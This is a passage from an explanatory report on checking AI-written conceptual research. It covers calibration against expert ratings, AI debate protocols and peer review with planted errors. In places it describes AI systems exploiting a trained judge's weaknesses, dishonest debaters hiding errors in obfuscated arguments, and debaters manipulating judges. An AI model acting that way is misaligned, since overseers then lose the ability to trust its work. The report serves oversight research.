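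The untrained model's mistakes matter to an overseer as much as the improvement from training. If she asks an ordinary judge model whether an objection defeats a paper, its approval may be weak evidence that the objection succeeds, as Drucker and Mahowald also found with counterexamples to definitions. She should first check how the judge rates several objections that experts consider worthless.

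She should also find out whether the developer used a similar judge to train the model that wrote the paper. The researchers hope to use trained judges to reward better conceptual reasoning, but they expect models to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead. A high rating from that judge would then be poor evidence that the paper is good.

### Turning ratings into a calibration test

Expert ratings can supply the outcomes that conceptual claims lack. The overseer asks the model for the probability that experts will rate a given objection to its claim as strong, then has experts rate the objection.

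She first collects objections to the paper's central claims from people and from several models, because objections from the AI that wrote the paper would share its blind spots. She then defines the event the model will predict, for example that three experts' overall ratings will average at least 0.5. In a new conversation for each objection, she gives the model the relevant part of the paper, the objection and the rubric, and asks how likely the event is. She doesn't mention who wrote the paper, since models tend to be more confident in work they think is their own. The experts see neither the model's probabilities nor the source of the objection.

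Suppose there are 40 objections, and the model gives each one a 10% chance of being strong. It expects four strong objections, but the experts find 12. In effect, the model was 90% confident that its claims would withstand each objection, and they withstood only 70%, so it was overconfident by 20 percentage points. Its Brier score is

(0.1 − 0.3)² + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.25,

which is no better than answering 50% every time.

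The gap is more than four standard errors if the 40 outcomes are independent. But it is only about 2.4 standard errors if the objections concern only eight claims, five per claim, and outcomes for the same claim have a correlation of 0.5.

The overseer should also report results for the serious objections separately, because a model may overrate bad objections and underrate good ones. If it gives 20 worthless objections a 40% chance each of being rated strong and 20 serious ones a 20% chance, and the experts rate none of the first group and 12 of the second as strong, these errors cancel out in the average. She has to choose the serious objections before the experts rate them, for example by having an expert outside the panel sort all the objections.

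Random mistakes by the raters can make a model look overconfident, just as wrong answer keys can. Suppose 10% of the objections are strong, the model gives each a 10% chance of being strong, and the panel misclassifies one objection in ten. The panel will call 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of them strong, and the model will seem overconfident by eight points. Double-checking reduces such mistakes, which are most likely near the threshold of 0.5. Cooper and colleagues found that ratings between about 0.2 and 0.8 were harder to determine than those near 0 or 1.

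It is also worth asking the model how likely it thinks the objection is to be strong, as well as how likely the experts are to rate it as strong. A model might answer 10% to the first question and 60% to the second. It could then be well calibrated about the experts' ratings while remaining just as confident in its paper. If the answers differ like this, the overseer should ask the model what mistake it expects the experts to make, and ask the experts to respond.

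The ratings can also suggest how much confidence the paper's argument deserves. Suppose the model gave the argument a 90% chance of being right before it considered two unrelated objections, and the experts' scores for centrality times strength are 0.3 and 0.2. Under the rubric, its confidence should fall to about

0.9 × (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.2) ≈ 50%.

If the model's 90% estimate already took these objections into account, this calculation counts them twice, so the overseer should test for that as she would with a paper's caveats. If the model still gives 90% after being shown the objections, she can ask it to answer each one and have the experts rate those answers too.

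### What the ratings cost

Rating a short text takes about 5 to 15 minutes, so having three experts rate 40 objections takes 10 to 30 hours. To be fairly sure of detecting a ten-point gap in claims held at 90% confidence, the overseer needs about 70 objections, which take roughly 18 to 54 hours to rate. Detecting a five-point gap would require about 290 objections and at least 70 hours, not counting discussion. For a single paper, she usually has time to look only for large errors.

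Long papers take longer to rate because the raters have to read them. Rushing may make the ratings worse. A commenter on the study by Baig and colleagues calculated that its researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion.

A judge model can reduce the amount of rating experts must do if they check a random sample of its work. Cooper and colleagues report that a model rates a new argument fairly accurately when it is given the rubric and three rated arguments against the same position. Suppose such a judge rates 20% of 400 objections as strong. Experts then rate a random 50 of them and find 32% strong, while the judge rated 22% of the same 50 as strong. Adding this ten-point difference to the judge's 20% gives an estimate of 30% for the full set. This works well only if the judge and the experts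 usually agree about individual objections. Otherwise the difference will vary so much from sample to sample that the overseer learns little more than she would from the 50 expert ratings alone.

### Whose judgement the test measures

LMCA depends heavily on one person, Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the August 2026 version. There are 2,140 ratings in total, so at least 782 critiques have only one. A model that learned her particular preferences would score better on these critiques than one that judged the arguments equally well but weighed them differently.

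The other raters are not entirely independent of her. Four of the people who rated critiques for the 2025 paper, including Cooper, were working at Redwood Research by August 2026. They know many of the same arguments and may share assumptions about which ones are good. Cooper and colleagues found that differences of interpretation caused much more disagreement than differences over final conclusions, but they acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

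An overseer can test whether the raters' own views change the verdict by recruiting panels with opposing views and scoring the model against each. Suppose a model gives each of 40 objections to a paper on Newcomb's problem a 10% chance of being strong. A panel of one-boxers finds 10 of them strong, and a panel of two-boxers finds 18. The model is overconfident by 15 points against the first panel and 35 against the second, so the overseer can conclude that the model underestimated the objections and doesn't need to decide which panel to trust. If one panel had found only two objections strong, or 5%, the verdict would depend on which panel the overseer used.

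Style can influence human raters as well as models. Cooper's team hid the source of each critique, but it was often obvious when a model had written one. In their dataset, model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and the team's long critiques are almost always strong, so a judge could rate critiques fairly accurately by recognising who wrote them. For her own test, the overseer can have a model rewrite all the objections in the same plain style, then check that each still makes its original point.

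None of this shows how often the experts are wrong. She can get a rough idea by including objections that provably succeed, such as a calculation that refutes one of the paper's numerical claims or a counterexample to one of its theorems. If the experts rate four out of ten such objections to central claims below 0.5, they may well be missing serious flaws elsewhere in the paper too, and the model could then be more overconfident than their ratings indicate.

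## Debate between AI systems

Experts usually rate an objection without hearing how the paper's author would reply. In a debate, one AI system defends a claim, another attacks it, and each can answer the other. An overseer can ask the debaters how likely they are to win, which tests their calibration without an answer key. She can also check whether a judge's confidence becomes more accurate after seeing the debate.

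### What debaters think of their chances

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten language models debate six policy motions. Each model wrote an opening speech before seeing its opponent's, then a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech it stated its chance of winning, privately in most conditions. Each of the four main conditions had 60 debates.

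One side wins each debate, so half of all debaters win, whoever the judges prefer. Calibrated debaters would therefore give themselves a 50% chance on average, and the two chances in a debate would add up to 100% on average. If the two sides' average chances are a and b, the debaters' overconfidence is

(a + b − 100%)/2.

| Condition | Average chance after opening | After closing | Overconfidence at the end |
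|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 33.3 points |
| Copies of one model, told that they are equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% | 25.2 points |
| Copies that see each other's stated chances | 63.5% | 74.2% | 24.2 points |
| Copies told that their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 7.1 points |

When two different models debated, their final estimates of their own chances of winning added up to about 167% on average. Even when models debated copies of themselves and had been told their chance of winning was 50%, their estimates had risen by the end.

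In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides put their final chance of winning at 75% or more. Both could be justified in some of these debates, because neither side had seen the other's closing speech. Suppose half of all speeches are strong, a strong speech always beats a weak one, and a coin toss decides between equals. A debater who knows only that her own speech is strong then has a 75% chance of winning. Both speeches are strong in a quarter of debates, and in those both sides can correctly give 75%. But calibrated debaters couldn't both be this confident in more than a third of debates. Each such debate produces one correct and one incorrect confident prediction. A 75% success rate therefore requires two more correct predictions, which have to come from two other debates because only one side can win each.

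The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. The tested models also had to argue for sides they hadn't chosen, and some may have still been playing that role when they placed their bets. Human debaters are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average, though individual estimates varied much more than the models' did.

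A debater's chance of winning also differs from the chance that its side is right. A model could think a motion is false and still expect to defend it successfully. The bets are therefore closest to the confidence expressed in a paper that its argument will survive criticism, and they give an overseer much less information about confidence that the conclusion is true.

Studies in which models debate to reach an agreed answer do measure how confident the models are of being right. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), the small open model Ministral was 98% confident on average after debating hard arithmetic problems with its peers, but only 14% of its answers were right. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers was also smaller after debate than after each model corrected its own work alone. *CRAwDAD* (2025) found that two models became much more confident after debating questions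 about cause and effect. Some of that increase may have been justified, since in 577 cases debate corrected the model that spoke first after it had given a wrong answer with over 90% confidence.

An overseer can run the test on a paper's own claim. Suppose a model estimates its chance of winning at 85% when it defends a definition of deception against a copy of itself, and at 60% when it attacks the definition. The two figures should add up to 100% but add up to 145%, so the model is overconfident by 22.5 points on average. Subtracting 22.5 points from each gives 62.5% and 37.5%. The model apparently does rate the definition as easier to defend than to attack, but by much less than its 85% suggests.

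Asking debaters to consider their opponent's case can reduce their overconfidence about winning. When Prasad and Nguyen told models to consider explicitly why the opponent could win, the models' average confidence in their own victory rose only from 67% to 70% during the debate. The final figure was still 20 points too high, since two opponents' chances of winning should average 50%.

### Why an honest debater might win

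Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable systems, both trained to win, defend opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so that the best way to win is to defend the right answer and point out the opponent's mistakes.

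The judge doesn't need to understand the whole question. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The change's author traces the calculation step by step, and the critic objects to a single step, which relies on a library of existing code. This leaves them disagreeing only about which version of the library is in use, and the judge can look that up.

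The 2018 proposal included a proof that a judge with limited time can use debate to get correct answers to any problem in PSPACE, the large class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge can reliably settle the last small disagreement.

### Whether judges become more accurate

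Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. Reading an AI-written paper is much like listening to that adviser, because the reader gets only one side of the argument.

In early experiments, the debaters had read a story that the judge couldn't see. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that judges were right 84% of the time when two people debated and 74% when a single person advised them. When AI systems did the debating and advising, there was no clear difference, with judges right 78% of the time after debates and 80% with a single adviser. In the human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

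*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Kenton and colleagues found that without this advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Conceptual research usually resembles the second situation, since a philosophical dispute can rarely be settled by a text that only the debaters have.

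Later experiments used questions on which judges already had opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, before and after three rounds with AI advisers built on GPT-4o. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy changed it little, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

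Debate also left the judges better calibrated. Their final verdicts had a Brier score of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the judges did slightly better than that after debate and considerably worse after consultancy. Judges in both groups were overconfident, especially those who were more than 80% sure.

One-sided advice did the most harm to people who had started out right. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct first answer, only 49% of judges still gave that answer at the end. This is a concern for anyone who assesses an AI system's research by reading its paper. However, experts had checked the answers to the COVID-19 claims against scientific articles, and the advisers could cite sources. A debater defending a definition of deception has much less evidence to cite.

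Carro and colleagues used the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 for both sides, chose scientific and technological topics that few people know about, and selected judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy didn't help. Part of the gain may come from judges simply doubting their initial answers, since they started below chance and random guessing would have brought them to 50%. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, which would give a standard error of about five points and put the final 57.6% only about one and a half standard errors above chance.

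Judges who were more confident were right more often, but their confidence was too high. In a larger sample that included judges who later discussed the debate in groups, 61% were right after reading the debate. Among those who were at least 85% confident, 75% were right, so this group was overconfident by at least ten percentage points.

Reading debates did not reliably make AI judges more accurate. When the researchers planted no beliefs in the judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false belief about the topic, reading a debate lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%. A debate might likewise reinforce an AI judge's firm views on Newcomb's problem.

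Nobody can measure the judge's accuracy on moral questions and matters of opinion, but experiments can show what else affects the verdict. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had four models debate 145 such questions in front of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the debaters took turns, the judge significantly favoured whichever spoke second. It also chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, regardless of which models debated and which side each defended. The researchers suspect that the judge's existing views played a large part in this, though some sides may have had better arguments.

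The debaters in that experiment won more often when they argued for positions they had said they believed beforehand. This supports the hope that honesty is an advantage, but only as far as the models' beliefs are true. If both debaters have learned the same mistake, they will defend the false side more persuasively. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those that went against the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant, so an overseer shouldn't expect the better-written case to be the sincere one.

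Human judges have similar weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested four persuasive devices, including jargon and extra length, in debates about detective stories. Taken together, the devices shifted people's verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

### One critic or a full debate

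Much of the benefit of debate may come from hearing a single objection. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved programming and logic problems, a second said whether it agreed with the solution and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of the five model combinations tested, adding the second model's assessment made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong solution. Further rounds of rebuttal rarely changed the verdict, which was the same in 94% to 99% of cases when the judge saw only the opening statements.

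In the two combinations where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also did less checking of their own. In one combination, 67% to 82% of the judge's correct verdicts included its own check without a critic, but only 16% to 31% did with one, because the judge tended to summarise what the critic had said instead.

Elasky and colleagues tested only tasks with answers that a computer can check, and they leave open whether the result extends to vaguer tasks. Replies may matter more in philosophy. Running a program shows whether a counterexample makes it crash, but a counterexample to a definition often fails because the critic has misread the definition, and the defender may be the first to notice. But a skilled defender can also explain away a good objection. An overseer can compare debate with a single critique on her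 own material, because the critique is the first part of the debate.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Debate works best when the honest debater can point to the mistake in the opponent's argument. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on experiments in which people debated physics questions, and describes how a dishonest debater can make this impossible. The dishonest debater uses an obfuscated argument, a long argument that contains a fatal error, but neither side knows where the error is.

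The simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above X either, so it has none. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without learning where a factor lies. If she attacks a true claim, she loses, and if she attacks a false one, the dishonest debater can split its range in two and repeat the argument.

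The honest debater can prove that the test for primes is reliable, but the dishonest one can reply that this proof probably also contains an error she can't locate. Whether a long argument comes from the honest debater or the dishonest one, the judge sees one side that trusts it and another that is sure it contains a mistake. Suppose each argument has 1,000 steps, and the only error is in one step of the dishonest argument. A judge who checks 50 of that argument's steps at random has only a 5% chance of finding the error.

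For RSA-2048, the honest debater could probably explain that mathematicians would have noticed an error in the proof, while nobody would expect them to have found the factors. Barnes and Christiano's physics examples had no such obvious difference. The two researchers also describe how to construct more such examples. The debater repeatedly picks and argues for a sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. Eventually she either has a true claim to defend or has accumulated enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything.

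Errors in a long paper can be hard to find even if the AI system that wrote it did not intend to deceive. If the system supports its definition of deception with 200 verdicts on cases, a critic may have good general grounds to think that at least one verdict is wrong but be unable to identify it. The critic's failure to find an error is therefore only weak evidence that the paper is correct. The overseer should ask the critic to list the errors it found and to estimate how likely it is that the paper contains a serious error it missed.

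### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which the critic doesn't need to locate the error. The prover divides a claim into sub-claims, and the critic, called the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a sub-claim and labels its probability too high or too low. They repeat the process on that sub-claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

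Suppose a prover claims that a definition of deception handles ten groups of cases correctly. Both systems know that it fails on exactly one group, but neither knows which. In the older form of debate, the critic has to pick a group to challenge and will be wrong nine times out of ten. Here the estimator can give each group a 90% chance of being correct, and give the claim about all ten a probability of zero. If the prover picks a group and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the definition handles that group and loses 0.9 when it doesn't. Its average gain is

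0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The prover can make a profit only if it knows more than the estimator about where the error is.

However, a dishonest estimator could give the same figures when the definition is correct for all ten groups. Each 90% would then be only ten points too low, yet together they would justify rejecting a true claim. An honest prover could gain 0.1 by challenging any one of them, but it would already have lost more on the claim as a whole. The protocol therefore raises the stakes in every round so that an honest prover can recover its earlier losses.

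How much the stakes must rise depends on ρ, which measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. If each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong. For an argument with five premises that must all be true, ρ is 5. If each premise has a 10% chance of error, the conclusion could be wrong up to 50% of the time. This matches the earlier example, where five premises at 90% gave the conclusion a probability of at least 50%.

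Arguments that rest on many separate pieces of evidence do much better. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the claim that most studies support a drug, in a case where two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4 whether there are 30 studies or 3,000. If the claim needed all 3,000 studies to be right, ρ would be 3,000.

They prove that an honest prover can expect a reward of at least

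1/ρ^(d + 1),

where d is the number of levels into which the argument is divided, while an estimator with enough computing power can hold a prover that is always wrong to almost nothing. With three levels, the guaranteed reward is 1/256 if ρ is 4 but only 1/160,000 if ρ is 20. The smaller this reward is, the more precisely the estimator has to work to keep dishonest provers below it, and in the proof its computation grows with the square of that precision. The bound also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each step. That is about 33,000 for five sub-claims and about a billion for ten.

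The guarantee for honest provers assumes that they can find an argument with a low ρ and that they know the answers to all its sub-claims. If no such argument exists, the prover loses even when it is right. An overseer worried about overconfidence may accept this bias towards rejection, but the protocol could reject much good philosophy. A typical philosophical argument is a chain of premises that must all hold, and independent arguments for the same conclusion are hard to find. For example, three arguments for one-boxing may all rely on the intuition that one should do what successful people do.

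The estimator must also know roughly what the prover knows. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving agreed that a much stronger prover could hide flaws from the estimator. Beth Barnes, who had described the original problem, praised the mathematics but didn't think it should much change people's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are. She pointed out that anyone can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part is accepting the honest ones. She was commenting on the 2025 version. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the definition of sensitivity, but honest arguments that are too sensitive still lose.

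A proof that honesty is the best strategy doesn't show that models will learn it in training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long texts, and the systems either learned strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory and the way models learn. But both systems started from a one-billion-parameter model that sometimes failed even to state a valid probability, so the result is weak evidence of what larger models would do.

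### When the last step is a matter of judgement

All these protocols end with a question that the judge can settle. In the debate about the computer program, the question was which version of a library was in use. A debate about whether developers should train models not to make false reports might instead end with a question the judge can't look up, such as whether deceiving a user is wrong even when it does her no harm.

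Dividing an argument into its premises helps to show where the uncertainty is. Suppose a judge is 80% confident in an argument that depends on five premises. After the debate she is nearly certain of four, but only 60% confident that harmless deception is wrong. Her confidence in the whole argument should therefore be no higher than 60%, so she has learned that she was overconfident by at least 20 points by her own standards. She has not learned whether harmless deception is wrong, and a judge with different moral views could have ended at 95%.

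The result can also depend on where the debate stops. Suppose the judge, asked about each claim separately, would assign 90% probability to each of the five premises but only 10% to the conclusion. These answers are inconsistent, because if the argument is valid and all five premises have a probability of 90%, the conclusion must have a probability of at least 50%. A debate that ends on one of the premises will support the argument, even though the judge would have rejected its conclusion. It isn't obvious which answer she should give up, since philosophers often reject a plausible premise because of what follows from it.

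A prover that chooses how to divide the question can exploit such contradictions. Charlie Steiner raised this problem in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, and Irving replied that systematic human bias is a big issue, though a protocol might withstand some kinds. An overseer can reduce the risk by having the judge give a probability for the conclusion as well as for the premise where the debate ended, and by letting each side propose its own way of dividing the question.

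Some knowledge may not break down into small steps that a judge can check. Barnes and Christiano note that experts are often justified in being 90% confident even when they couldn't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step, because they rely on concepts and instincts formed by long experience. A philosopher's sense that a definition is on the wrong track may be a justified instinct of this kind or a prejudice of her school, and a debate in small steps gives the judge no way to tell which.

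### Running a debate on a conceptual claim

Suppose a paper states 90% confidence that its definition of deception is correct. Before the debate, the overseer has a judge read the claim and the paper's argument for it, then write down the probability that the claim is right. Without this estimate, the overseer couldn't tell how the debate changed the judge's view.

She then chooses two models from different companies and has each defend the definition in one debate and attack it in another. They should write speeches of the same length simultaneously, so that neither has the last word. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that limits of up to 150 words stopped models from learning to manipulate the judge during training. According to the paper, however, a critic may need more room to explain a subtle error, and tasks involving value judgements may behave differently.

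The order in which the speeches appear can matter too, so she prepares each debate in both orders. An AI judge should see each version in a new conversation, and several people can each read one. Suppose the judge started at 80% and these are the probabilities afterwards:

| Defender of the definition | Defender's speeches first | Critic's speeches first |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72% | 64% |
| Model B | 60% | 52% |

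The average is 62%, a fall of 18 points. It is 12 points higher when model A defends the definition and 8 points higher when the defence comes first. Neither difference is related to whether the definition is correct. An overseer who had run only the first debate would have seen a fall of 8 points. She should repeat each version several times to see how much the figures vary by chance.

For comparison, other judges read only the paper's argument and the first critique. If they also reach about 62%, the later rounds added nothing, and she can use the shorter format for the rest of the paper. If they reach 45%, the defender's replies made a large difference. She should read those replies herself, or have experts rate them, to see whether they answered the objection or only distracted from it.

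If she uses several judges, they should vote without discussing the debate. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment, weighting people's votes by their confidence raised the accuracy of group decisions from 46% to 65%, while discussion after the debate did not make individual judges more accurate. Groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did worse when they had to reach a consensus, because copies in the minority often switched to the majority's answer even when their own was right. On a conceptual question, she should also report the verdicts of judges with opposing views separately, as she would with panels of experts.

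The overseer can learn more by repeating the procedure on 20 of the system's claims. A calibrated judge can't expect a debate to raise or lower her confidence on average. If she expects it to fall from 80% to 62%, she should already be at 62%. An average fall of 18 points over many claims therefore means either that the judge trusted the claims too much at first or that the debates are misleading her.

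To find out which, the overseer mixes in claims with known answers, such as claims about what a decision theory implies, half of them true. Suppose the judge starts with 80% confidence in each of these claims. If debate lowers her confidence to 78% on the true claims and 45% on the false ones, it is helping her tell them apart, and her Brier score improves from 0.34 to 0.13. If her confidence falls to 62% on both kinds, her score still improves, to 0.26, but only because she has become less confident about everything. In that case, the same fall in her confidence in the paper's claims is not evidence against any particular one.

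## Borrowing from peer review

Journals and conferences, like an overseer, have to judge research before anyone knows whether it will hold up. They usually rely on peer review, in which a few other researchers criticise a paper and recommend whether to publish it. To find out how well this works, researchers have sent the same papers to separate groups of reviewers, and have planted errors in papers to see how many the reviewers find. An overseer can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones nobody has found.

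### How often two committees agree

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two committees that worked independently. In 2014, the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). In 2021, the committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023).

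These rates look low mainly because both committees rejected most papers. In 2021 each accepted about 23%, and two committees choosing at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35% of papers. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. NeurIPS does not seem unusual. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulated pairs of committees for ICLR, another machine-learning conference, and found a disagreement rate for 2021 that matched the one at NeurIPS.

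The committees' own doubts explain only part of this. The researchers who led them could mark a recommendation as one that might go either way. After Beygelzimer and colleagues allowed for those marks, the committees still disagreed about 16% of the papers. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite verdicts. The organisers later showed some leaders the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two had disagreed. In 48% of the responses, the leader called the paper borderline, and in 45% stood by the original decision. In only 7% did the leader think the other committee had been right, although in some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed.

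The authors were even more confident. Their median estimate of a paper's chance of acceptance was about 70%, when the actual rate was 26%.

Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into the paper's quality as all its reviewers saw it, the reviewer's general harshness, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. Shared quality had a variance of 1.28 and personal opinion a variance of 1.27. After correcting for harshness, two reviewers' scores for the same paper should therefore have a correlation of

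1.28/(1.28 + 1.27) ≈ 0.50.

Averaging three reviewers' scores should cancel out some of their personal opinion. If their opinions were independent, the averages from two committees would have a correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3) ≈ 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee influenced each other, which made their shared opinions look like part of the paper's quality. An overseer who wants three independent opinions should therefore collect them before the reviewers talk.

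Cortes and Lawrence also checked the papers' citations seven years later. Scores were unrelated to citations among accepted papers, but rejected papers with higher scores were cited more. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations measure influence rather than truth, but this finding is some reason to take a panel's rejection of an AI-written paper more seriously than its approval.

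### How many planted errors people find

NeurIPS reviewers judge novelty and importance as well as correctness, so their disagreements don't show how well they detect mistakes. Medical journals have tested that directly. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Fiona Godlee and two colleagues added eight errors to a paper that the BMJ was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied found an average of two of the eight errors. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

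Sara Schroter and colleagues got similar results in 2008. They added nine major errors to each of three reports of medical trials and recruited 607 reviewers, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. The reviewers found about 30% of the errors on average. *Keep calm and carry on* gives the average as 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine, depending on the report.

With detection rates this low, a favourable review is weak evidence. Suppose 30% of papers contain a serious flaw, and a reviewer finds such flaws 25% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If she reports no flaw, the chance that the paper has one is still

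0.3 × 0.75/(0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7) ≈ 24%.

Training reviewers may not help much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on review quality, though the results varied and the margin of error was wide. In one of these trials, reviewers spent just under two hours on a paper whether or not they had training. An overseer who can pay for several days of an expert's time may do better than these journals.

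### What AI reviewers catch

Results for AI reviewers depend heavily on the model and the type of error. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), experts marked the errors in solutions to difficult problems. On most of its datasets, leading models did at least as well as conservative estimates of expert performance. But even when the right and wrong answers were both known, it was often unclear exactly where the error was.

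Dycke and Gurevych (2025) reported much less encouraging results in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. They altered 133 papers so that a finding no longer followed from the results, for example by turning a correlation into a causal claim. For comparison, they also made harmless changes such as switching to British spelling. They measured how much each kind of change affected an AI system's score, the tone of its review and its attention to soundness. In all twelve setups, which used models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, the faulty reasoning did not affect these measures significantly more than the harmless changes did.

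Newer systems catch far more errors. The AAAI conference on AI gave an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) tested the same system on 783 planted errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, and *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and also had the systems review clean copies to measure false alarms.

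| Study | Field | Errors caught by the best system | Share of that system's flags on clean copies that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues | AI | 64% | Not measured |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Eight fields | 72% | Not measured |
| Litvak | Psychology | 71% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics | 71% | 3% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning | 81% | 13% |

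If a reviewer that catches 70% of serious flaws finds none, the chance that the paper has one falls from 30% to 11%, compared with 24% for the human reviewer above. But the studies of people and of AI systems used different papers and errors, so they don't show that AI reviewers catch nearly three times as many flaws.

The averages also hide the weaknesses that matter most for conceptual work. The AAAI system caught 76% of correctness errors but only 45% of errors concerning a paper's significance. The stage that looked only for significance problems had caught 53%, so some of its findings never reached the final review. In a survey of authors and reviewers, the most common complaint specific to the AI reviews was poor judgement of novelty, significance and impact. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, human reviewers wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole,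 so an overseer's panel should include both people and models.

Combining models helps too. Litvak's best system caught 71 of the 100 errors, and all the systems together caught 93, whereas running the same model three times found nothing new. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that its authors had reported all their measures. A philosophy paper can similarly leave out the best-known objection to its view, and an AI reviewer may not notice.

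Instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Code, an AI agent for programming, caught 29% of the errors when Zubeldia and colleagues asked it in one sentence to write a referee report, and 61% when they gave it detailed instructions. Even with the detailed instructions, it never opened the cited papers, though it could have. A system that had to read them caught 47% of the false statements about cited work, while no other system caught more than 27%. An overseer should therefore require the reviewer to read the cited papers and check the log to confirm that it did.

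False alarms are a separate problem. In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, fewer than 10% of most systems' flags on clean copies were clearly false, but among flags about mathematics, the share was 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. AI systems made most of these judgements, and the count of false flags excluded ambiguous ones. Conceptual work would probably produce many more ambiguous flags, because experts often disagree about whether an objection succeeds.

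### A review procedure for conceptual papers

These benchmarks record what a reviewer flagged but not how confident the reviewer was, and they mostly leave out questions of interpretation. An overseer therefore has to test her own reviewers on the kind of work she wants to judge.

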